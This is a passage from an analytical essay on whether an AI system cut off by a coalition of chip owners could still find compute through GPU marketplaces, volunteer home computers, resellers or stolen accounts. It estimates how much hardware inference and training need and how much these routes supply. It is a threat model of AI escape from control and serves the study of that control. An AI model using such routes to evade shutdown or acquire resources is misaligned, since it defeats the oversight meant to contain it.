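# Decentralized and stolen compute as routes around coordinated withholding

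## What coordinated withholding is and how compute is measured

Coordinated withholding is a joint refusal by chip owners, cloud companies and their suppliers to provide computing power, or compute, to a particular AI system. They would do this if the system had proved dangerous and its developer could not end the danger by switching off its own machines, because a copy was running elsewhere. Someone might have stolen the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or the system might have copied itself to outside machines.

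The case for withholding begins with the weights, a file that does nothing until chips multiply the numbers in it. The chips that do this well are GPUs, which carry out many calculations in parallel, and similar processors such as Google's TPUs. They are expensive and sit mostly in large data centers, and a handful of companies own most of them. If those companies and the governments over them formed a coalition and refused to run an AI system, it would have nowhere to run at large scale. The coalition could also restrict the supply of new chips. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and who holds them, describes the supply chain in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the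 most complex machine that the factories need. A system that kept access to some existing chips would still have trouble getting new ones.

A simple objection is that a coalition can own most of the world's AI chips and still leave enough of them outside its control. If it holds nine tenths of the world's AI compute and the system needs only a thousandth, the remaining tenth is a hundred times what the system needs. This outside compute, meaning computing power that the coalition does not directly control, includes GPUs rented on open marketplaces, home computers lent to shared projects, hijacked servers, stolen cloud accounts, and data centers that accept cryptocurrency. The dispute is therefore about how much outside compute a system could actually get and how much it would need, neither of which is determined by the coalition's market share.

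### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Dividing a job's size in FLOP by a chip's speed in FLOP/s gives the time the job takes. A chip's speed depends partly on how precisely it stores each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4.

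To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center GPU from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists its rated speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, divides each chip model's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of those chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

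The H100-equivalent is a convenient unit, but it leaves out memory. A chip's memory capacity determines whether a model fits, and its memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read what is stored there. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. Yet *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture-capital firm Wing, reports that it delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's output on a 70-billion-parameter model. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found a similar gap worldwide, with the capacity to run AI agents growing by that factor while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

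A count of H100-equivalents also leaves out the speed of the network between chips. An H100 reads its own memory at about 3,350 gigabytes per second, while a good home internet connection, at one gigabit per second, carries an eighth of a gigabyte per second, roughly 27,000 times less. Eight GPUs in eight houses may be the same number of H100-equivalents as eight in one server, but the two setups perform very differently on most AI work.

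### Running a model, sharpening it, and training its successor

A cut-off AI might want compute for three purposes, and they differ in what they need by factors of thousands.

The cheapest is inference, running copies of a model that already exists. The first hurdle is memory:

memory for weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

Parameters are the individual numbers in a model's weights. A trillion parameters stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each take up 500 gigabytes. A common server has eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so the weights fit in one machine. That leaves only 140 gigabytes for the software and the working data for each conversation. Wing estimates that a 405-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision needs about 1,053 gigabytes with overhead, about 30 percent more than the weights alone. The same margin here would bring the total to 650 gigabytes,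 slightly more than the server has, though an operator could reduce the overhead by running fewer or shorter conversations. At 8 bits the model would need two such servers, and at 16 bits it would need four. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits loses some quality.

Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or two trillion FLOP for a trillion-parameter model. Eight H100s could in principle do that in an eighth of a millisecond, but reading the model's 500 gigabytes of weights from their combined memory takes about 19 milliseconds. This limits a single conversation to about 50 tokens per second. The server's total output can be far higher, because one pass through the weights can serve many conversations at once.

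Training follows a different formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Of the six operations that training needs per parameter per token, two run the token through the model and four work backward to find how each parameter should change. Pretraining, the stage that builds a model's general abilities, might plausibly use 20 trillion tokens of text. For the same trillion-parameter model, that comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If an H100 sustains 40 percent of its rated 8-bit speed, which is a generous assumption, the run takes about 42 million GPU-hours. A thousand H100s would need almost five years, and 20,000 would need three months. If used for inference, the same thousand GPUs would fill 125 servers, each with its own copy of the finished model.

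This comparison makes withholding look somewhat more effective than it is, because it assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many large models are sparse, meaning they route each token through a small part of the network, and the formula counts only the active parameters. If a trillion-parameter model activates 50 billion parameters per token, training needs a twentieth of the computation, and a thousand H100s could finish the run in about three months, though the weights still need the same amount of memory.

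However, the formula covers only the successful run, and a developer also uses a lot of compute on runs to learn how to do it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for research and experiments rather than final training runs. Pretraining also needs chips that exchange results constantly, which favors one large site. But low-communication training relaxes this requirement by letting distant nodes (single machines or tightly connected groups) work alone for many steps between exchanges.

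The compute needed to keep up with leading models also rises every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. The largest site known to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. In theory, it could do the dense trillion-parameter run in little more than a day. A cut-off system that spent months pretraining a successor on what little compute it could get might well produce one that was already behind the leading models.

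Post-training is the later and usually smaller training that sharpens a model's abilities. Its compute needs fall between those of inference and pretraining, and they are hard to estimate because they vary by method. Training the trillion-parameter model on 10 billion further tokens takes a two-thousandth of the pretraining arithmetic, less than a day on a thousand H100s. Memory is the harder requirement to meet. Standard methods store about 16 bytes per parameter, because they keep corrections and running averages alongside the weights, so the model needs 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 GPUs, just to begin training. Methods that freeze the model and train a small add-on need much less memory. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from its successes, can need much more computation, because the model must first generate all those attempts.

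So withholding could severely limit one use of compute and barely affect another. Preventing a system from pretraining a successor might mean denying it thousands of well-connected GPUs for months, but preventing it from running at all means denying it every suitable server, since one is enough to run a copy.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

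Chip makers had by then sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 29 percent outside the five companies is therefore nearly 6 million. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world total, or about a million, and xAI's two Memphis sites held another 550,000. That leaves about 4 million with specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave and with many smaller owners that nobody has fully identified.

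These totals are a year old, and the stock has grown quickly since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that quarterly additions grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Even if the five companies keep their share, the amount of compute outside them grows with the total, while a given model still needs the same size of server.

Compute use is distributed differently from compute ownership. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab just under a million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used about 6.1 million. Their share of all running compute depends on how long chips take to go from sale to operation. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it is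 six months, 12 million were running and they used about half. Epoch AI concludes that the leading developers probably used less than half, which seems fair, though the margin is thinner than that conclusion suggests.

Ownership matters more for withholding, because an owner can stop renting to a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their compute. But owners do not always know who is using their machines. Four of the five big owners rent machines to outside customers, some of whom rent them out again, and a thief with a customer's password is hard to tell from the customer. The 71 percent is therefore an upper bound on what the five companies could withhold, reachable only if they could identify everyone using their machines.

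### Chips outside the five companies

Leading developers use under half of the compute, but much of the rest is probably in use too. Epoch AI says it likely goes to smaller AI developers, companies that run openly published models, image and video generation, biology, and the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. Much of the cloud capacity is under long-term contract. GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which would be unlikely if large amounts of hardware were idle. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

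Large blocks of compute are sometimes rented. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. But Anthropic had revenue, lawyers and a recognized name. A cut-off AI would have to bid against such customers, and either find an owner willing to serve it or get someone else to sign the contract.

An owner outside the five companies can still be within a coalition's reach. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, where one government could order both specialist clouds and giants to join the refusal. About 10 percent has gone to China, where the US government's orders would have no force. All these owners also need replacement chips and spare parts, which come through the suppliers named above unless China's own chip industry provides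 them.

The one large real-world test of denying chips to someone is the United States' restriction on exports of advanced AI chips to China, in place since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, perhaps a third of all the compute in the country. Whether such controls succeed depends on how much compute they are meant to deny. Epoch AI thought smuggling on that scale was unlikely to close much of the gap between Chinese companies and the largest American ones, so the controls somewhat constrained the largest projects. But they could not stop people in China from getting a single machine with eight good GPUs. The analogy has limits, since the smugglers' customers were firms with buildings, staff and bank accounts, who could wait months for a delivery. An escaped AI system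 would have none of these unless people supplied them.

World totals can't settle the matter, partly because they omit some of the relevant hardware. Epoch AI counts dedicated AI chips but not the graphics cards in home computers. Each source of outside compute also has to be assessed by how much it has supplied to working jobs rather than how many machines it lists, what it costs and who would pay, how long the supply lasts, and whom it still depends on. The duration matters because a copy of a model can restart on another server after a day, while a pretraining run needs months. Dependence can remain even when a marketplace is open to everyone, since some of the machines it lists may be in a coalition member's data center.

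## GPU marketplaces open to anyone: Akash, Vast.ai and io.net

A GPU marketplace is a website where owners of GPUs rent them out by the hour at prices they set. An owner may have one gaming computer or a whole data center. The company that runs the marketplace usually owns no machines. Vast.ai and Salad work much like other rental sites, with one company in charge of each. Akash and io.net run part of the marketplace on a blockchain, a record that many independent computers keep and none can alter alone. Akash calls its network a "cloud of clouds" and describes access to it as permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the technical rules can join without an operator's approval.

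If that description holds, these marketplaces are an obvious weak point in coordinated withholding. Renting a GPU is legal and takes minutes, so a cut-off AI system with some money would not have to steal compute. A coalition would also have no operator it could ask to refuse the system. The seriousness of the weakness depends on how much of the process runs without an operator and how many GPUs are available to rent.

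### How a job gets onto a stranger's machine

On Akash, a hardware owner installs the network's software and publishes on the blockchain what is available and where it is. A customer writes a file describing the program, the hardware it needs and the highest price they will pay. Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes the rest of the procedure. The customer posts the request to the blockchain with a deposit of at least about $5, which opens an order for about five minutes. The owners' software compares the order with their available hardware and bids automatically, usually within two minutes. When the customer accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease, which fixes the price and reserves the machine.

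The customer then sends the detailed instructions directly to the owner. The blockchain publicly records which account has leased what hardware from whom, but not these instructions, so only the owner receives the details of the software. The owner's machine downloads the program in a container, which bundles it with everything it needs to run, and starts it within about a minute.

The deposit sits in escrow, and the blockchain pays the owner a little of it every six seconds. Akash's *GPU Rental Pricing* puts the average bid for an H100 in November 2026 at $2.73 an hour, which makes each payment just under half a cent. The lease runs until the customer closes it, the owner closes it (which Akash says is rare) or the deposit runs out, which stops the program at once. To stay on one machine, a system would have to keep paying, and the owner would have to leave the lease open.

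Overclock Labs, the American firm that develops Akash, still runs the marketplace's main website, where customers sign in with an email address and pay by card while the firm handles the blockchain for them. In May 2026 it moved customers who hold their own tokens to a separate program that they can run themselves (Beauchamp 2026, *Introducing Console Air*). Those customers don't need an account with Overclock Labs, so the firm could not shut them out of the marketplace just by blocking them from its website.

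Akash still depends on Overclock Labs. For the second quarter of 2026, the firm asked the network's token holders for $292,581 for engineering, in *Core Engineering* (2026), and another $620,342 for support and maintenance, in its *Q2 2026 AEP Support Services Proposal* (2026). The two requests total more than three times what the whole marketplace earned from leases in the previous quarter. The code is open and others could take it over, but somebody would have to pay them. The rules can also change quickly. During a spam attack in March 2025, the core team and the operators of the blockchain's computers adjusted transaction costs within hours, according to Javed, in *2025 Year in Review*. Own Your Mind, an unofficial review, praises Akash's openness to new owners but marks it down because Overclock Labs falls under US jurisdiction. Akash may also soon use a different blockchain, since token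 holders voted in November 2026 to move the token to Solana, a much larger network, according to CoinMarketCap's *What is Akash Network (AKT)?* (2026).

A company runs Vast.ai and controls access to it. According to its page for owners, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, an owner must create an account, pass an identity check, sign a hosting agreement and install Vast.ai's software before listing a machine. Customers pay by card through Stripe or in cryptocurrency through Coinbase or Crypto.com. Nearly anyone can join, but Vast.ai can close any account, so a coalition with the company's cooperation would not need to persuade individual owners.

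### How many GPUs Akash really has

Akash is the easiest of these markets to check because it publishes its capacity. In its review of 2025, the company claims more than 1,000 GPUs deployed and an average utilization of 60 percent. *Akash Network AKT* (2026) reports that on June 23, 2026, the network listed 249 GPUs from 61 providers, and customers were using 119 of those GPUs. On another day, AMBCrypto (2026) found 217 GPUs available from 61 providers.

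Other counts also show the decline. The earliest row below comes from Akash's own capacity page. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* reports the quarterly averages, which come from the crypto research firm Messari. The figures for the last quarter of 2025 are calculated from Messari's percentage changes.

| Period | Providers | GPUs listed | GPUs in use | Share in use |
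|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 73 | 645 | 427 | 66% |
| October–December 2025, average | 63 | about 786 | about 197 | 25% |
| January–March 2026, average | 58 | 334 | 84 | 25% |
| June 23, 2026 | 61 | 249 | 119 | 48% |

(Messari puts utilization in early 2026 at 33.7 percent, which does not match its own counts of 84 and 334.)

Akash's revenue provides an independent check on Messari's count of 84 GPUs, because customers pay only for what they lease. Lease revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $253,250. At $2.50 an hour, a typical price for a good data-center GPU, that would pay for 101,300 GPU-hours, or about 47 GPUs running constantly through the quarter's 2,160 hours. Spread over 84 GPUs, it comes to about $1.40 per GPU-hour, which is plausible for a mixture of data-center GPUs and cheap gaming cards. Some of the revenue also came from customers who rented only CPUs. The revenue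 and the count are roughly consistent, and both indicate a very small market.

The same check casts doubt on the claim about 2025. Customers spent $3.15 million on Akash that year. If 60 percent of 1,000 GPUs had been rented all year, each rented GPU would have earned about 60 cents an hour, which is roughly the rental price of a gaming card and far too low for an H100. The figure of 1,000 probably counts every GPU that had ever joined, or describes a peak that did not last.

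One reason it did not last is that Akash had been paying for much of the supply. Through a series of incentive programs, token holders' common fund paid owners to put good GPUs on the network for fixed terms. Akash's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3* lists contracts for 456 H100s, 88 H200s, 160 A100s (the model before the H100) and 104 gaming cards, at a total cost of about $10.3 million. By early 2026, customers had spent a total of about $5 million on Akash (Javed, 2026, *Q1 2026 Report*). The fund recovered some of the programs' cost by taking part of what customers paid for those GPUs. But owners had supplied the GPUs because their income was guaranteed, and the guarantees were temporary.

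When the contracts began to expire, Overclock Labs warned that the GPUs would leave the network. In its proposal *PIP3.5*, it asked for money to keep 24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 A100s for another 12 months. Those 120 GPUs would be nearly half of the 249 listed in June, and they probably make up most of the data-center GPUs on the network. They also seem to bring in most of the revenue. Figures in Overclock Labs' *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) show earnings of $2,297 a day in February, while the whole network averaged about $2,814 a day that quarter. This comparison assumes that the proposal's figures cover only this program, as its fee rules suggest. Overclock Labs contracts for these GPUs, finds customers for them and collects the rent, so this open marketplace depends heavily on one American company for its best GPUs.

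This small amount of hardware is still enough to matter for inference. If the H100s and H200s are in the usual servers of eight, they make up 11 servers, each of which could hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, though the H100 servers would have little memory to spare. Akash already offers ordinary customers a similar service, AkashML, which runs openly published models on the network's GPUs. According to Javed, it was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day in early 2026. That is about 20,000 tokens a second, equivalent to 400 continuous conversations at 50 tokens per second each. Many of those tokens were probably customers' input, which takes less computation per token than writing a reply, and the models may well be smaller than a trillion parameters.

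All 120 GPUs together amount to about 100 H100-equivalents, too few to pretrain a trillion-parameter model quickly. The sparse run that would take a thousand H100s about three months would take these GPUs about two and a half years, and the dense version would take nearly half a century. Both estimates assume fast links between the machines. Until 2026 Akash did not support InfiniBand, the fast networking used in large training clusters, and Overclock Labs acknowledges that the marketplace could not host jobs that needed it. Akash now offers InfiniBand clusters for fixed terms, but customers have to request a quote, which again means dealing with a company.

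### Larger claims from Vast.ai, io.net and others

Vast.ai is much bigger. It advertises more than 20,000 GPUs in over 40 data centers, although another of its pages gives the number as 10,000. *Vast.ai's 2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports more than 1,000 machines with the RTX 5090, a recent gaming card. As a very rough guess, a third of the listings are data-center models such as the A100 and H100. That would be about 7,000 GPUs, enough for several hundred servers with eight GPUs each. But many of them are not grouped in eights, and other customers are already renting some of those that are.

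Salad has a large network of gaming computers, which makes it less useful for big models. Even its "Secure Cloud", the more professional of its two services, does not offer the H200, the B200 or the SXM version of the H100, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel's *Salad Cloud*. (SXM is the form of the chip that plugs into a server board with fast links to its neighbors. The PCIe form is a separate card with slower links.)

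io.net has made the largest claim, more than 300,000 verified GPUs as of early 2026. If those were H100s, the network would match Colossus 1, the whole xAI site that Anthropic agreed to rent. They are surely not, and the claim leaves open both what models they are and how many customers use. One can at least work out what real use would look like. An RTX 3090, an old gaming card, rents for about 16 cents an hour on Akash. If 300,000 GPUs were all busy at that price, they would earn $420 million a year, more than 130 times what customers spent on Akash in 2025. Without revenue figures somewhere near that scale, the number shows at most how many machines have registered.

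Registration counts can also overstate supply. io.net has rewarded owners in its own token for connecting machines, which gives people a reason to register GPUs they do not have. In 2024 it received large numbers of these fake listings and added tests to check that machines have the hardware their owners claim. "Verified" presumably means that a GPU has passed these tests. A GPU can pass and still be too slow, too old or too unreliable for anyone to rent, so 300,000 is not a sensible estimate of what io.net adds to the supply of outside compute. A few thousand useful data-center GPUs is more plausible, but that is a guess.

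GPU.net, another marketplace with roots in cryptocurrency, advertises 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. The average of almost 2,900 per provider is far more than any hobbyist owns, which suggests that GPU.net counts the fleets of commercial cloud companies as its own supply, whether or not those machines are available to rent.

### What happened when testers tried to rent

Jordan Nanos, Daniel Nishball and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, tried several of these markets as ordinary customers. In *Akash Network*, they report that they requested a single H200 on Akash but could get neither an H200 nor an H100. They then requested older AMD chips and gaming cards, and after a few hours nobody had bid to supply even an RTX 4090. They concluded that Akash was basically not ready for any workload.

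That verdict is too harsh in general, since Akash had paying customers throughout 2025 and 2026, and its H100 price in November 2026 came from recent bids. But on a network this small, a few large customers can lease all the good GPUs, leaving none for someone who needs one today, so the total number listed is a poor measure of what a newcomer could get.

Vast.ai did better, giving the testers a working machine in the Czech Republic, though Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Vast.ai*, call its quality unpredictable. The customer gets a container on someone else's computer and cannot use the standard tools for running one job across many machines. Clusters are available on request, but the testers did not get to try one. They recommend Vast.ai mainly for individual developers and hobbyists. Unreliable machines would be only a nuisance to a cut-off system that wanted to run a copy on one good server,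 because it could try another when the first one failed. They would be a bigger problem for a training run, where one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others.

GPU.net listed SXM H100s and H200s, but every attempt to book one ended in an error message. The testers eventually got a PCIe H100 and a machine with two L40S cards, a cheaper data-center model. Each started in about two minutes, but one lacked the driver software that a GPU needs. The testers made only a handful of requests on each site, and the sites may have improved since. Still, the results were fairly consistent. The testers could get single GPUs of middling quality somewhere, but they mostly could not get the kind that large models need.

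### Whose data center it is

The locations of the testers' GPU.net machines are probably the most important result of the tests for withholding. The machine labeled "North America" was in the Montreal data center of NexGen Cloud, which sells computing under the name Hyperstack, and the one labeled "Australia" was in Sharon AI's Melbourne data center. Nanos, Nishball and Patel's *GPU.net* treats the use of different companies' data centers mostly as a convenience, since it gives the customer access to several clouds at once.

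A coalition could leave a decentralized marketplace alone and go to the companies that run the buildings. NexGen Cloud and Sharon AI are registered businesses in countries where a government can give them orders, and they can turn off their own machines whatever any marketplace records. The usual argument that no coalition can control a decentralized marketplace is about matching customers with owners. Perhaps no one can stop a blockchain from recording a lease, but the lease is useful only if a machine carries it out.

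Two machines are too few to establish where the other 121,000 are, but Akash's own documents suggest that its supply is similar. *Providers & Leases* defines a provider as a data center or infrastructure operator, and its sample listing places a machine with Equinix, one of the world's largest data-center companies. Javed notes that Akash's setup tool can also install the provider software on machines that the provider rents from another cloud, so some providers may own no hardware.

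Owners may not know who is using their machines, which is again a problem for a coalition. NexGen Cloud dealt with GPU.net, which dealt with SemiAnalysis. On Vast.ai, customers may not know whose machines they are renting either, and the testers could only guess the hosting company from the machine's internet address. So a coalition would have to get data centers to ask resellers who their customers are, or to stop supplying resellers that cannot answer. The second option is crude, but it might not cost the data centers much when GPUs are scarce and other customers are waiting.

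Resale also makes it hard to total the GPUs these markets offer. The same GPU in Montreal might appear in Hyperstack's own catalog, on GPU.net and on a third site, and Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI chips presumably already includes it. Much of what the marketplaces list is then another way to get access to part of the 29 percent of AI compute that the five largest owners do not have, and possibly to some of what they do have, rather than extra hardware.

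### Whether supply would grow to meet demand

Supporters of these marketplaces argue that they are small because few people have needed them so far, and that owners would list more machines if a large paying customer arrived. The Defiant describes a growth plan by Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, that aims for 11,000 professional data centers and 7 million small ones. A coalition might help such a plan, because customers it had turned away would look for alternatives.

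The winter of 2025–26 was a partial test of whether owners list more machines when demand rises, because demand for GPUs rose sharply everywhere. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract went up by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, and GPUs for rent on demand sold out, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). During this shortage, Akash's average capacity fell by 57.5 percent from one quarter to the next. Expiring subsidies explain part of the fall, but if owners did respond to demand this way, those who lost subsidies should have stayed or others should have replaced them. Good GPUs seem to have gone wherever the rent was highest, usually outside the open marketplaces.

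Akash's business recovered in the spring. The 120 subsidized GPUs cost about $4,570 a day, twice what they earned in February. In May they earned $4,950 a day, slightly more than their cost, and spending reached $7,130 on May 28. So a marketplace can keep good machines when its customers pay enough, and a cut-off system with a large budget could presumably attract some more. But the recovery came from higher prices and fuller use. Akash had fewer GPUs in June than its winter average, so a new customer would have been bidding for machines already in use.

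Akash could also get more GPUs from people's homes. Akash (2026) announced in February that people with an RTX 4090 or 5090 at home could apply to rent it out through a new program called Homenode. Four months later the network still had only 249 GPUs in total, though Homenode was in early testing and that count may not have included all of its machines. The cards' limited memory is a more lasting problem. A 4090 has 24 gigabytes and a 5090 has 32, so a model with 500 gigabytes of weights would need at least 21 RTX 4090s or 16 RTX 5090s, working together over home internet connections. Home cards suit smaller models much better, and it would be hard in any case to withhold compute from a dangerous system that could run on a single card.

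Starcluster, Akash's most ambitious plan for data-center hardware, would raise up to $75 million from investors to buy about 7,200 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, each more than twice as fast as an H100, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Akash Network Ditches Cosmos SDK, Eyes Solana as New Home*. That comes to about $10,400 per GPU, well below what these chips have sold for, so the budget looks optimistic. If the plan succeeded, it would multiply Akash's capacity many times over, but the GPUs would sit in professional data centers whose operators Akash had vetted and bound by five-year contracts. A coalition could identify and contact those operators, and Akash would have to buy all the chips from Nvidia.

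## Home computers: Folding@home and Petals

Akash's Homenode program pays people for the use of gaming computers they already own, but scientists have been borrowing home computers for free since the 1990s. Home computers are an awkward kind of outside compute for a coalition because a million of them have close to a million owners, while many marketplace listings come from data-center companies that a government can order to stop. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, has borrowed the most home computing so far. Its work is very unlike running a large AI model, so a later system, Petals, gives a better idea of how home computers handle that.

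### The rise and fall of Folding@home

To simulate a protein, a computer calculates the forces between its atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats this billions of times. When Folding@home began in 2000, simulating the folding of even a small protein could take one computer thousands of years. Its founders replaced the one long simulation with many short, independent ones. A volunteer installs a program that downloads one of these, called a "work unit", runs it in the background for tens of minutes to a few days, sends back the result and downloads another.

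About 30,000 devices were taking part in Folding@home at the start of 2020. The project then turned to the proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that it passed a million devices in under three months. By the project's own count, its speed was just under 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on March 20, 1.5 × 10¹⁸ five days later and 2.43 × 10¹⁸ on April 12. The April 12 speed was higher than that of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

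Zimmerman and colleagues, who run the project, think many people joined because they felt helpless and wanted something to do. Joining was also easy because the program took minutes to install and cost only electricity. The project already had a core of hardware enthusiasts, who form teams and compete for points. A few of them can contribute a great deal. One team with about 40 active members ranks seventh among all teams for daily output, according to the forum thread *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026).

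By October 31, 2025, Folding@home had slowed to about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 1 percent of its peak. Its speed halved every ten months on average, though it probably fell faster at first. Rosetta@home, a similar project, has lost about 86 percent of its speed since September 2020. Of the 4.5 million computers that have registered with it, about 23,000 are active.

A cut-off AI system would struggle to attract as many volunteers as Folding@home did in the spring of 2020. Folding@home had a cause that almost everybody shared, while this system would be asking for help after governments and large companies had called it dangerous. It might still find some supporters, and it could pay others. But Folding@home's following before the pandemic seems a better guide to the number it could recruit than the 2020 peak, and even that smaller following took two decades to build.

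Folding@home also depends on its own servers, which hand out the work and collect the results. A coalition that wanted to stop a project built this way could approach the servers' hosts rather than the volunteers.

### What the peak comes to in H100s

An H100 is rated at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. Folding@home's 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second therefore equals the rated speed of about 2,500 H100s. AI jobs never reach the rated speed, and at 30 percent utilization it would take about 8,000 H100s to match Folding@home.

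Both numbers are small by current standards. Gensyn's *GPT@home*, an essay from a company that builds decentralized training systems, notes that Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s, which is more than six times Folding@home's peak at rated speed. Chip production has grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, or about 22,000 a day. At that rate, Broadcom ships the equivalent of Folding@home's peak in three to nine hours.

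The conversion is also rougher than it looks, partly because of how the project counts FLOP. Folding@home's *FLOPS* explains that a GPU can compute an exponential in one operation, while an ordinary PC (x86) processor needs about 20. The project's headline figures are in x86 operations, so they count that one GPU step as 20 FLOP. Most steps are plain additions and multiplications, which count the same either way, and overall the x86 figure is about twice the "native" one. Nvidia's rating for the H100 includes no such adjustment, so a fairer comparison would use about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ native FLOP/s, which is 1,200 H100s at rated speed.

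No one measured the peak directly, either. Zimmerman and colleagues counted the devices that took part during a three-day window and multiplied by an assumed speed for each. They counted about 280,000 GPUs, at 3.53 trillion x86 FLOP/s apiece, and 4.8 million processor cores, at 12.7 billion, for a peak of 1.01 × 10¹⁸. This is less than half the better-known figure. The project's website uses a longer window, so it counts more machines that may not have been running at the same time. But the GPU speed Zimmerman and colleagues assumed is only a third of what a good gaming card from 2014 could reach. Protein simulation also relies mostly on 32-bit arithmetic, and many gaming cards are faster at the 16-bit arithmetic that AI uses. There are errors in both directions, and I would not trust the conversion to better than a factor of three.

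Folding@home differs from a cluster of H100s mainly in how its machines work together. A volunteer's computer contacts the project's servers only at the beginning and end of a work unit, so a slow home connection hardly matters. Most large AI jobs need their chips to exchange results constantly. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a network with Folding@home's peak speed could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar in size to GPT-4's. But that takes the x86 figure at face value and assumes that the machines lose no time waiting for each other. Over home connections they would lose time, even with low-communication training. The AI job most like protein folding is running many separate copies of a small model, one per card, each answering its own requests.

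### Machines people own and machines they lend

Folding@home's peak used only a tiny share of the world's gaming hardware. The total in use is uncertain, but if people buy 40 million gaming GPUs a year, counting laptops, and keep them for five years, there are 200 million. If the average one is rated at 25 trillion 16-bit operations per second, together they could do 5 × 10²¹ per second. That equals 5 million H100s, or about Google's whole stock of AI chips at the end of 2025.

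This is the theoretical maximum, and nobody has come close to it. Even if there were no more GPUs in 2020 than this estimate, the 280,000 in Folding@home were about one in 700. The same turnout today would supply the equivalent of about 7,000 H100s at rated speed, which is more than in 2020 because the cards are faster.

Electricity explains some of the gap. If each of those GPUs drew 200 watts, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it cost its owner 3 cents an hour, or about $22 a month. A person might hardly notice paying that for a few months during a pandemic, but the total for all the GPUs was $8,400 an hour. By Zimmerman and colleagues' count, these machines matched about 1,000 H100s running at rated speed, or 3,400 running at 30 percent utilization. At Akash's November 2026 price, those H100s would rent for between $2,800 and $9,300 an hour. So old home machines are cheap to use only when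 their owners pay for the power. Newer cards do much more per watt, but a system that had to pay for home computing might not save money by avoiding data centers.

Memory requirements reduce the supply further. Most gaming cards have 8 to 16 gigabytes, which is too little for many useful models. If one in 50 has 24 gigabytes or more, there are 4 million such cards, and a turnout of one in 700 would provide about 5,700. Together, they could hold roughly 250 copies of a model with 500 gigabytes of weights. That would be worrying if the cards could work together over the internet as they would inside a server.

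### Splitting one model among many homes

Petals is an attempt to run large language models on volunteers' computers. Alexander Borzunov and colleagues released it in 2022 so that people without data-center hardware could use the largest openly published models. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a list of the same length to the next. Each volunteer's machine can therefore hold a few consecutive layers instead of the whole model.

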